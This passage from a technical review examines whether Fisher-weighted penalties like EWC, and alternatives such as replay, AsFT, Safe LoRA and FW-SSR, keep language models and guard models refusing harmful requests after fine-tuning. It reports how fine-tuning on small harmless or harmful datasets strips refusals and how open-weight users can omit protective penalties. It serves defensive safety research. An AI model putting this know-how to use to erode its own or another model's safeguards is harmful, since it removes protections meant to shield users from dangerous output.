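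The Fisher that defines the alignment-critical part has a similar problem. Das and colleagues say they compute it from gradients of the new task's loss, although an appendix mentions "alignment-sensitive tokens" instead. If they do use the new task's loss, the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues would mark the directions to which the new task is most sensitive, and penalising changes in those directions may do little more than slow the new learning. As a check, they moved the weights along each eigenvector and counted refusals, which dropped more for larger eigenvalues. But a change that strongly affects a model's outputs in general would probably disturb its refusals too.

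One ablation result casts doubt on the others. Das and colleagues show that the two parts of the update are perpendicular by construction, so the cosine between them is always zero and penalising it has no effect on training. Yet they report that removing this penalty raised drift by 11.4%. Either their program differs from their formulas or differences of this size arise by chance. If they arise by chance, the 17.2% attributed to the Fisher term could be chance too, since it is not much larger.

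### Guard models

A guard model is a language model that screens prompts or answers for other models. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), Hossain, Puppala and colleagues fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. One of them, IBM's Granite Guardian, refused 85% of harmful prompts before this training and none afterwards.

Their remedy, Fisher-Weighted Safety Subspace Regularization (FW-SSR), restrains the model's activations, the numbers computed inside its layers, instead of its parameters. It works as follows:

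1. Run 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts through the original model and record the activations at the last token in several layers.
2. In each layer, find 32 directions that capture most of the variation in these activations, giving extra weight to the difference between the average harmful and the average harmless prompt.
3. During fine-tuning, run safety prompts through both the changing model and a frozen copy of the original. Penalise the squared difference between their activations along the 32 directions, with a separate weight for each.
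4. Every 20 steps, compare the gradient of this penalty with the gradient of the new task's loss. Raise the penalty strength if they conflict and lower it if they agree.

Hossain and colleagues compute the weights by averaging the squared activation along each direction, without any gradient of the output probabilities, so the weights are not Fisher information despite the name. A direction with large activations gets a high weight even if it has no effect on the answer. Because the method compares the old and new models on stored safety prompts, it is closer to replay than to EWC.

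The table gives the share of harmful prompts that each model refused, in per cent:

| Guard model | Original | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with FW-SSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 85 | 0 | 75 |
| WildGuard | 35 | 5 | 20 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 5 | 15 | 25 |

These percentages come from only 20 prompts, so each prompt counts for 5 percentage points, and refusals were identified by keyword search. Guard models normally give a verdict such as "unsafe" instead of refusing, which may explain why the original LlamaGuard scored only 5%. After ordinary fine-tuning, Granite Guardian didn't comply with the harmful prompts either. All its replies were incoherent or off-topic, so the training seems to have broken the model in general.

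In a larger, more informative test of WildGuard over four benchmarks, the share of harmful prompts that got past its safety training was 9.2% originally, 17.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.6% with FW-SSR. Yet in the last layer tested, the activations had moved almost exactly as far along the safety directions with FW-SSR as without it (17.17 and 17.21), so limiting movement at that layer doesn't explain the improvement. Hossain and colleagues believe that the penalty sharpened the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts. They give no results for equal weights, so it is unknown how much their weighting contributed.

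### Replay compared with EWC

Alssum and colleagues ran the most useful comparison, because they tested EWC itself alongside several methods that don't use a Fisher penalty. They fine-tuned their safety-trained Llama-2-7B with LoRA on school mathematics, on judging the sentiment of film reviews, and on writing code. The data in this test were harmless. The table gives the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer, averaged over three benchmarks, followed by the score on the new task, both in per cent:

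| Method | Maths: unsafe / score | Sentiment: unsafe / score | Code: unsafe / score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
| DER | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2 / 22.0 | 0.2 / 87.3 | 0.0 / 20.1 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
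| MagMax | 16.0 / 22.8 | 2.2 / 90.4 | 9.3 / 14.6 |

DER (Dark Experience Replay) stores safety prompts together with the safety-trained model's logits for them. During fine-tuning, it penalises the squared difference between the new logits and the stored ones. Unlike EWC, it measures the change in outputs directly at every step instead of predicting it from the anchor. It also avoids saturation, because the penalty for a given change in the logits doesn't shrink when the model is very confident.

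EWC did much worse than DER on maths and code. On maths, it barely reduced learning, but the model still gave unsafe answers to 44.8% of harmful requests, so a stronger penalty might have helped. On code, the penalty already cut the score by more than half, and the model still gave more unsafe answers than with DER. The table shows only one EWC result per task, so it doesn't rule out a better penalty strength for each. But a company serving many customers would have to tune the penalty for every new dataset.

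A-GEM also stores safety examples, but if a training step would raise the loss on them, A-GEM removes the conflicting part of the gradient. This protected safety about as well as DER, without reducing performance on sentiment or code. Refresh Learning combines replay with a brief unlearning step scaled by the inverse of the Fisher. It had the lowest rates of unsafe answers, but they were only about half a percentage point lower than DER's, and the experiment doesn't separate the Fisher's contribution from that of replay.

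MagMax merges models after training. For each parameter, it compares the change from the original to the safety-trained model with the change from the original to the final model, and keeps the larger change. It protected safety better than EWC on maths but slightly less well on the other two tasks.

EWC does not need the old data during fine-tuning, but this advantage matters little to a company that did the safety training itself and still has the examples, especially since a few hundred are enough.

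### Matching outputs on the customer's data

In this comparison, Learning without Forgetting penalised the squared difference between the old and new models' final hidden states on the customer's own data. The results on maths and code suggest that limiting changes in the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts can preserve its refusals better than EWC does.

A KL penalty does much the same with the output probabilities. An adaptive KL penalty changes its strength during training, for instance by pulling the model harder towards the old one on batches that look harmful. Anyone who can run safety prompts during training can penalise the KL divergence on them directly instead of relying on EWC's approximation.

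Alssum and colleagues then replaced 10% of the customer's data with harmful examples. They left EWC out of this test because it balanced safety and learning poorly. DER kept unsafe answers at 2.3%, 5.9% and 1.7% on the three tasks, compared with 76.7%, 78.3% and 86.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. Lisa did about as well, at 1.8%, 6.6% and 1.2%. It alternates between safety data and customer data while pulling all parameters equally towards recent values. Strong protection is therefore possible without Fisher weights if safety examples are available.

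All three figures for Learning without Forgetting are identical to those for harmless data, which may be an error. When 20% of the mathematics data was harmful, its rate of unsafe answers rose to 55.6%, while DER's was 3.5%. As with memorising new facts, the penalty then opposes what the model would learn from the new data.

Replay also made models refuse more harmless requests that look dangerous. With 10% harmful data, models trained with DER refused between 8.9% and 16.1% of these requests, compared with about 1% for ordinary fine-tuning and between 1.4% and 3.0% for Learning without Forgetting.

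### Constraining the direction without a Fisher

In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) subtract the parameters of a model without safety training from those of the safety-trained version, and call the result the alignment direction. During fine-tuning, they split each update into a part along this direction and a part perpendicular to it, and penalise the squared length of the perpendicular part. The penalty weights all perpendicular directions equally, and the method uses neither safety data nor Fisher information.

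They tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA, using 1,000 training examples of which 0% to 20% were harmful. The table averages the results over five such proportions:

| Method | Unsafe answers (%) | Accuracy on the new task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 21.5 | 83.3 |
| SafeInstr (mixes in safety examples) | 16.2 | 83.9 |
| Lisa | 14.5 | 79.9 |
| Safe LoRA | 6.8 | 81.0 |
| AsFT | 4.1 | 83.8 |

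Most of the improvement came from the runs with harmful data. With harmless data, ordinary fine-tuning produced only 2.4% unsafe answers and AsFT 1.6%.

Yang and colleagues argue that a model stays safe when moved far along the alignment direction but quickly becomes less safe when moved in the direction of harmful updates. They found those updates by training on harmful examples, so moving further along them would be expected to make the model less safe. They also measured the cosine between the harmful updates and the alignment direction, which averaged 0.00063, so the two are almost perpendicular.

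If the alignment direction is a single direction, as those cosines imply, AsFT is almost the same as an L2 penalty. In a layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, it would leave one direction free and restrain the other 16,777,215 equally. The formula can also be read as sparing every direction spanned by the columns of the weight difference, but for a square matrix of full rank, that would leave nothing to penalise. On the single-direction reading, the good results probably come from restraining fine-tuning in general. A comparison with an L2 penalty of the same strength would show whether they do.

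### Repair after fine-tuning

One can also fine-tune a model without restraint and repair it afterwards. Safe LoRA does this by projecting the finished LoRA update onto directions derived from the same weight difference that AsFT uses. It worked fairly well in Yang and colleagues' tests but less reliably in Alssum and colleagues'. With 10% harmful data, it reduced unsafe answers from 76.7% to 24.4% on maths but only from 78.3% to 72.4% on sentiment.

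Curvature can guide such a repair too, though it then protects the new task instead of the old one. Let g be the gradient of the loss on safety examples and H the curvature of the new task's loss, both computed at the fine-tuned model. The step that improves safety most for a given amount of damage to the new task is

δ = −η H⁻¹ g

where η sets the size of the step. The inverse makes the step long in directions that hardly matter to the new task and short in those that do.

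If the new task's curvature is 10 for one parameter and 0.1 for the other, and changing either improves safety equally, an ordinary gradient step harms the new task about 25 times as much as a curvature-guided step that gives the same initial improvement in safety. The repair uses gradients and curvature from the fine-tuned model, so it doesn't depend on a Fisher computed before the parameters moved. It still requires examples that represent the safety behaviour, and someone must be willing to carry it out.

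## Where the argument fails for safety-relevant directions

A direction in parameter space is safety-relevant if a small move along it changes the model's safety behaviour. A Fisher penalty can protect refusals only if the Fisher information is large along these directions and the estimate remains roughly accurate as the model trains. There are objections to each of the argument's five premises, though some have good replies.

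### Average damage and the worst prompt

The argument uses the Fisher information averaged over a dataset that represents the safety behaviour, but people judge a model's safety by its worst answers. If a model refuses 999 requests for bomb-making instructions and answers the next one, the refusals don't make up for the answer.

Averaging does the most harm when the data reflect everything that users ask. Suppose that 1 prompt in 10,000 is harmful. Parameter u affects only refusals, with a Fisher value of 1 on harmful prompts and zero on the rest. Parameter v affects only ordinary answers, with a Fisher value of 0.01 on ordinary prompts. The average Fisher value over the whole dataset is 0.0001 for u and about 0.01 for v. If the new task's gradient is the same size for both, EWC lets u move about a hundred times as far as v, although u is the more sensitive parameter on the prompts it affects.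 Raising λ 10,000-fold would protect u properly but would also make the penalty on v 10,000 times as strong.

One could instead compute the Fisher on harmful prompts alone, which gives u a value of 1. A small sample may be enough. In Alssum and colleagues' replay tests, 50 examples worked nearly as well as 250. *Safety at One Shot* (2026), a paper on repairing models after fine-tuning, reports that the gradients of different refusal examples lie in a few shared directions. One general example therefore gives almost the same update as a whole batch.

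However, a Fisher computed on safety data is still an average over prompts. If the average KL divergence over 100 harmful prompts is 0.01, it could be 1 on one prompt and zero on the other 99. A divergence of 1 is enough to lower the probability of a refusal from 99.9% to about 36%. A developer could compute a separate Fisher for each category of harmful request and use the largest value for each parameter, but this only helps with categories in the sample. A request in another language, or one disguised as fiction, may depend on parameters that have no effect on any of the sampled prompts. The shared gradient directions don't rule this out, because they may reflect a general readiness to refuse, while recognising an unusual request as harmful may depend on something else.

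The measured effect of fine-tuning on safety also depends on the benchmark and the judge. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found this when they tested fine-tuned models with 1,840 harmful requests from four benchmarks, using one automatic judge for harmful content and another for compliance. The two judges gave conflicting results even for models trained on general instructions, which rarely give the incoherent replies that make automatic judges unreliable. Fisher information computed on one set of prompts is therefore a weak proxy for safety behaviour in general.

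### Confident refusals

Because of saturation, the EWC penalty on reversing a behaviour is weakest where the model is most certain. Safety training that makes refusals more confident would therefore weaken the penalty meant to preserve them.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct extra safety training on 256 or 10,000 examples, then computed the Fisher information on 100 harmful requests, one block of weights at a time. In most layers, the extra training lowered the largest eigenvalue about a hundredfold.

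Ordinary fine-tuning easily removed the refusals, even though the Fisher information on them was low. After the extra training, both Llama versions gave no unsafe answers on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of harmful requests. Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned all the weights on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca for about 25 steps. The rate of unsafe answers rose to 59.6% for the version trained on 10,000 safety examples and to 85.7% for the one trained on 256.

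The hundredfold drop probably exaggerates the effect on the exact Fisher. Guo and colleagues used the empirical Fisher, with refusals written by GPT-4o as the labels. When the probability of a labelled token rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the empirical value falls a hundredfold but the exact value falls only about ninefold. The measurement is consistent with saturation, but we can't tell from it how small the exact Fisher becomes.

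If safety training makes all the safety Fisher values a hundred times smaller, making EWC's λ a hundred times larger cancels the change. A strong enough penalty would also keep parameter moves small enough for the KL formula to be correct. But a model is more confident about some refusals than others, so a λ large enough to protect the most confident ones would almost freeze the parameters behind the hesitant ones and block changes the new task needs from them. Measures that don't saturate, such as logits reversal, might work better, but Liu and Chang tested that method on images and image-text questions, not on refusals.

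Even with a well-chosen λ, a developer doesn't know how far the parameters can safely move. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises earlier work on "safety basins", regions of parameter space in which a model stays safe until its safety collapses abruptly at the edge. Saturation is one possible explanation. Suppose that fine-tuning steadily lowers the margin between refusing and complying from 7 to −7, and that the model always gives the more probable response. It will refuse every time until the margin reaches zero, then switch to always complying. The Fisher computed at a margin of 7 reflects only the slope at that point, so a developer can't use it to predict where the switch will happen.

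The damage may also depend on interactions between parameters, which EWC's diagonal penalty ignores. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) transplanted weight matrices from safety-trained models into versions without safety training. Refusals transferred mainly with the MLP layers, which process each token's representation separately, and much less with the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. But transplanting more safety-trained blocks sometimes made a model refuse fewer harmful prompts. Replacing whole blocks is a much larger change than EWC would allow, so interactions may matter less for small changes.

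### Whether safety has directions of its own

The third premise is that changing the weights does damage along only a few directions, and that the new task doesn't need those directions. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the base model's values from those of the released chat model, then used a singular value decomposition of the difference to rank directions by how far training moved the weights along them. They took the top directions as candidates for a "safety subspace". In another version, they replaced the chat model with a base model they had trained only on safe answers.

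They then fine-tuned each chat model on 20,000 maths problems, and separately on 4,000 harmful requests with harmful answers. They kept only the part of each update that lay along the top directions, a step they call parallel projection. If these directions were specific to safety, keeping them should preserve much of the harmful update's effect and little of the maths update's. As a control, they repeated the projection with the same number of directions chosen at random from the decomposition.

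The table gives the results of keeping a quarter of the directions. Harmfulness is the average score GPT-4o mini gave to answers to harmful requests, on a scale from 1 (least harmful) to 5. Each cell gives the values before fine-tuning, with the top directions, with random directions, and with the full update, in that order.

| Model | Maths accuracy after maths training (%) | Harmfulness after harmful training |
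|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 13 / 21 / 16 / 36 | 2.80 / 3.29 / 3.11 / 4.07 |
| Llama-2 7B | 20 / 24 / 23 / 30 | 1.74 / 2.34 / 1.91 / 3.41 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 47 / 53 / 50 / 61 | 1.55 / 1.80 / 1.66 / 2.09 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 61 / 64 / 63 / 72 | 1.47 / 1.71 / 1.55 / 2.16 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 74 / 74 / 75 / 81 | 1.30 / 1.56 / 1.44 / 2.12 |

Keeping the top directions preserved more of the harmful update's effect than keeping random ones in all five models, and more of the maths update's effect in four. In the fifth, Qwen-2.5 7B, keeping a quarter of either kind had almost no effect on maths performance. The share of an update's squared length that survived grew in proportion to the number of directions kept, whichever directions they were, so the updates were not concentrated in the top directions. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions affect behaviour strongly in general and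 have no special connection with safety. The harmfulness scores also fit poorly with AsFT's assumption that a model can safely move along the alignment direction.

Next they trained Llama-2 7B on a mixture of 80% maths problems and 20% harmful examples, which raised its maths accuracy from 20% to 30% and its harmfulness from 1.74 to 3.08. This time they used what they call orthogonal projection, removing the part of the update along the top directions and keeping the rest. Maths accuracy and harmfulness both fell further as they removed more directions. Removing the top directions lowered accuracy more than removing random ones did, for about the same reduction in harmfulness.

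Ponkshe and colleagues also measured how much the main directions of different updates overlap. Safety training and harmful training change the same behaviour in opposite ways, so if safety had its own directions, these two updates should share them. All the updates overlapped more than chance would predict. But among the chat model's alignment update, the harmful update and the maths update, the alignment and harmful updates were never the pair that overlapped most, in any layer of any model. The activations showed no separation either. Harmful prompts from two collections sometimes had less in common with each other than with maths prompts.

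They checked several other explanations. Projecting single layers of Qwen-2.5 1.5B did not separate safety from learning any better, and neither did using a model that had learned safety from pairs of better and worse answers. In the two models they checked, scores on a general knowledge test stayed almost constant under the projections, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the results. They also cite earlier work in which freezing the weights that seemed critical to safety was not enough to keep a model safe.

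These experiments don't test a Fisher penalty directly. The candidate directions show where safety training moved the weights, whereas the Fisher's eigenvectors show where the outputs are sensitive to changes in the weights. Training might move the weights a long way in a direction that hardly affects refusals, and only slightly in a direction that refusals depend on.

Ponkshe and colleagues also removed directions after training had finished, while a penalty acts during training and lets the model find another solution. In the first two-parameter example, where task B needed only u + v = 2, ordinary training ended at u = 1, v = 1. Resetting u to zero afterwards would leave a loss of 0.5 on B, whereas holding u near zero during training lets v rise towards 2 to compensate. The drop in maths accuracy under projection may therefore be larger than the drop a soft penalty would cause.

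Studies of gradients, which are closer to the Fisher, support the premise better. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that gradients from safety examples lie in a few directions, while those from maths and code spread over many more. Guo and colleagues found a similar contrast in the Fisher, whose largest eigenvalue averaged 49% of the sum of the top 64 on refusals and 27% on science questions. Using only 100 examples inflates both figures, but it doesn't explain the difference between them, because both samples were the same size.

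A new task can affect safety-relevant directions even when there are few of them. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* also reports that the safety and task gradients conflict. How much they overlap seems to depend on the task. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) compared gradients in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The gradients from harmful prompts had little in common with those from plainly harmless prompts, but much more with those from harmless prompts that look risky, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

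A customer who wants a maths tutor may lose little from a penalty on the refusal directions. But a pharmacy or a computer security firm needs the model to answer questions that resemble harmful ones, and the penalty could make it refuse these legitimate requests.

Work by Chen and colleagues also suggests that the model can learn both to refuse harmful prompts and to answer harmless ones that look risky. Their method, GOAL, finds the main directions of the gradients from harmful prompts and removes them from the gradients of the risky-looking harmless ones. What remains, if it isn't zero, still reduces the loss on the harmless prompts. In their tests, GOAL reduced unnecessary refusals and kept the model safe on harmful prompts. But GOAL also trains the model to represent the two kinds of prompt differently, so removing those directions may not account for all of the improvement.

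### Drift during fine-tuning

EWC computes its Fisher values once, before training on the new task starts. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that fine-tuning can damage safety even if its first steps avoid the sensitive directions completely. Their theory has three conditions:

1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** A few eigenvectors of the safety Fisher have large eigenvalues, and the remaining eigenvalues add up to almost nothing.
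2. **Initial orthogonality.** At the start, the gradient of the new task's loss has almost no component along those eigenvectors.
3. **Curvature coupling.** As the parameters move, the gradient turns towards them.

They also assume that the safety-trained model already gives the ideal answers with exactly the right probabilities, so the safety loss has no first-order term. An appendix relaxes this assumption.

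The derivation treats training as a smooth path along which the parameters always move against the gradient g of the new task's loss, so dθ/dt = −g(θ). Because g depends on θ, it changes along the path at the rate −∇g g, where ∇g is the Hessian of the new task's loss. The parameters therefore accelerate by +∇g g. After a short time t, they have moved by

θ(t) − θ_A ≈ −t g + (t²/2) ∇g g

Now consider only the part of this move along the sensitive directions, with each distance multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. The term −t g contributes almost nothing, by the second condition. The third condition sets the weighted length of ∇g g along these directions to at least γ, so the drift is at least about γt²/2. The safety damage is half the square of the weighted distance:

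½ (γt²/2)² = γ²t⁴/8

If training lasts twice as long, the drift is 4 times as large and the damage 16 times.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters, u and v. Refusals depend only on u, which has a Fisher value of 10, and the new task's loss is −v − uv. Training starts at u = v = 0, where the slope for u is zero, so at first only v changes. Once v has increased, the slope for u is −v, so training increases u too. Between t = 0.2 and t = 0.4, u grows from about 0.02 to about 0.08, and the damage grows from 0.002 to 0.032.

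The proof of the quartic law has a gap. The quadratic formula for the damage has an error of third order in the size of the whole move, including the part along insensitive directions. The whole move grows in proportion to t, so this error can be of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. The proof subtracts this error from its lower bound but later drops the term. The law therefore needs a further assumption about the error, although the result for the drift doesn't.

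Even if the law holds, this kind of damage starts slowly. When a task's gradient points along a sensitive direction from the beginning, the damage grows as t² and is larger early in training.

Springer and colleagues tested parts of the theory. They computed gradients on 100 safe answers and used random projection to compress each weight matrix's gradient to 4,096 numbers. In every type of weight matrix, the Fisher's eigenvalues fell steeply after the first few, which supports the condition that sensitivity is low-rank. As with Guo and colleagues' measurements, a sample of 100 answers makes sensitivity look more concentrated than it is.

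They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B on seven datasets. For each result, they compressed the weight change δ with the same random projection R and calculated an overlap score:

(Rδ)ᵀ F (Rδ)

Apart from the projection and a factor of one half, this is the damage that the full Fisher predicts for each weight matrix. The table gives the models' actual harmfulness, again on a scale from 1 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged it from their answers to 520 harmful requests. Each cell gives full fine-tuning first and LoRA second.

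| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B: full / LoRA | LLaMA-3.2-3B: full / LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 / 2.07 | 1.77 / 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 / 2.68 | 1.76 / 1.31 |
| Maths, 100 random examples | 3.42 / 3.63 | 1.38 / 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 examples selected to weaken safety | 3.68 / 3.15 | 3.70 / 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 / 3.94 | 3.82 / 4.71 |
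| Bad medical advice | 3.86 / 3.92 | 3.65 / 2.46 |
| Harmful requests with harmful answers | 3.98 / 4.55 | 4.51 / 4.89 |

With full fine-tuning, bad medical and financial advice had overlap scores similar to openly harmful data, while the three ordinary datasets scored much lower. The selected Alpaca examples made both models much more harmful, but their scores were not clearly higher than those of the ordinary datasets. The scores also matched harmfulness poorly for the maths examples on Qwen3-1.7B, where these examples raised harmfulness almost as much as bad medical advice did.

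With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suspect that LoRA introduces new dominant directions, which Fisher information computed before fine-tuning doesn't cover. They also describe safety damage as unavoidable, yet LoRA training on summaries or maths left LLaMA-3.2-3B no more harmful than before.

The experiments did not measure curvature coupling, the condition that separates the theory from simpler ones, because it takes too much computation. The overlap score can't substitute for this measurement. It depends on the total weight change, so it is the same whether the task pushed the weights directly into the sensitive directions or they drifted there later. The results are better evidence that Fisher information predicts damage than that curvature causes the drift.

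Guo and colleagues offer indirect evidence that fine-tuning can weaken safety even when the task does not push against it at the start. They selected the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training data. Fine-tuning on these still raised the share of unsafe answers to 53% to 55% in the three Llama versions, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. A second selection method gave 62% to 71%. These results fit the theory of drift, but the selected gradients may also have partly overlapped with the sensitive directions from the start.

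The theorem describes training without protection, so it doesn't directly apply to EWC. Checking the first gradient for overlap would miss the later drift, but an EWC penalty depends on how far a parameter has moved, whatever moved it. In the two-parameter example, ordinary training takes u to 0.54 by t = 1 and causes damage of 1.5. With an EWC penalty and λ = 1, u reaches only about 0.09, and the damage is about 0.04. Removing the u component from every update would hold u at zero.

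EWC remains vulnerable if the sensitive directions change. If refusals depend on u at the anchor but on both u and v once v has moved, EWC still doesn't protect v. In an appendix, Springer and colleagues allow for such changes but assume that the Fisher changes at a limited rate. The sensitive directions can then rotate by at most an amount proportional to the distance the parameters have moved, divided by the gap between the large and small eigenvalues. Their result holds only if the coupling is stronger than a constant that reflects this rotation, and they didn't measure the coupling or the constant.

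Guo and colleagues measured the Fisher before and after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. Its largest eigenvalue on refusals became 11.2 times as high in one weight matrix of the last layer but fell in the middle layers. On science questions, the last-layer value rose only by a factor of 1.2. Guo and colleagues believe that the sharper curvature makes refusals fragile. But an empirical Fisher with refusals as labels also rises when the model stops refusing, because the model's errors on those labels grow. The increase may therefore be a result of the loss of refusals rather than its cause. Either way, the Fisher values from before fine-tuning no longer described the model afterwards.

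Two points weaken this objection. First, Guo and colleagues trained without a Fisher penalty, and a penalty that keeps the parameters closer to the anchor should keep the Fisher closer to its original value. Second, the safety information can be updated during training. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* argues for re-estimating the safety direction at every step, and reports that a single example is enough. But this requires safety data throughout fine-tuning, which EWC is meant to avoid.

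Relying on short training runs doesn't solve the problem either. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned with LoRA, gave unsafe answers to 2.4% of harmful requests after training on 100 Alpaca examples, but to 44.8% after 5,000. A customer's dataset could easily be that large. EWC might hold up better than LoRA alone, because it pulls the parameters back towards their original values more strongly the further they move.

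The diagonal approximation adds to the risk because it can greatly underestimate the effect of coordinated changes to many weights. Springer and colleagues kept the off-diagonal entries within each compressed matrix, so their favourable results don't show that the diagonal alone would predict damage equally well.

### Who applies the penalty

EWC adds a penalty to the training loss, so it protects a model only if the person training it includes that penalty. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and wants it to answer harmful requests can leave the penalty out. Publishing the anchor and the Fisher values with the model would not prevent this.

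*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) groups defences by whether they act during safety training, during fine-tuning or afterwards. The paper favours defences that act during fine-tuning, as a Fisher penalty does, for their balance between safety and performance. But it argues that limiting only the weights, as EWC does, is not enough, so it also limits the activations. Anyone who controls the fine-tuning can remove both limits, whereas defences built into the original safety training stay with the downloaded weights. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* lists several of these built-in defences, including training against simulated attacks and turning the model's internal representations of harmful content into noise.

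A company that fine-tunes its private models for customers can apply the penalty even when a customer uploads harmful examples. The penalty must then outweigh the new task's direct reward for unsafe answers. A λ large enough to do this would also restrict fine-tuning for customers with harmless data. Alssum and colleagues' comparison does not show how EWC performs with harmful data.

The best case for the penalty is that much of the damage is accidental. A customer who trains a model on 100 harmless examples probably doesn't want to remove its refusals, and might gladly accept a default setting that preserves them. But cooperative customers also have easier options. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, training on 10 safety examples returned the rate of unsafe answers to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 safety examples were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless ones.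 This repair mostly preserved general performance, although one version of Llama lost about 11 percentage points on a reading test.

Guo and colleagues restored some of the safety behaviour without further training by making the fine-tuned Llama models begin their answers with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". Unsafe answers fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model trained on 10,000 safety examples, and from 85.7% to 34.8% in the model trained on 256.
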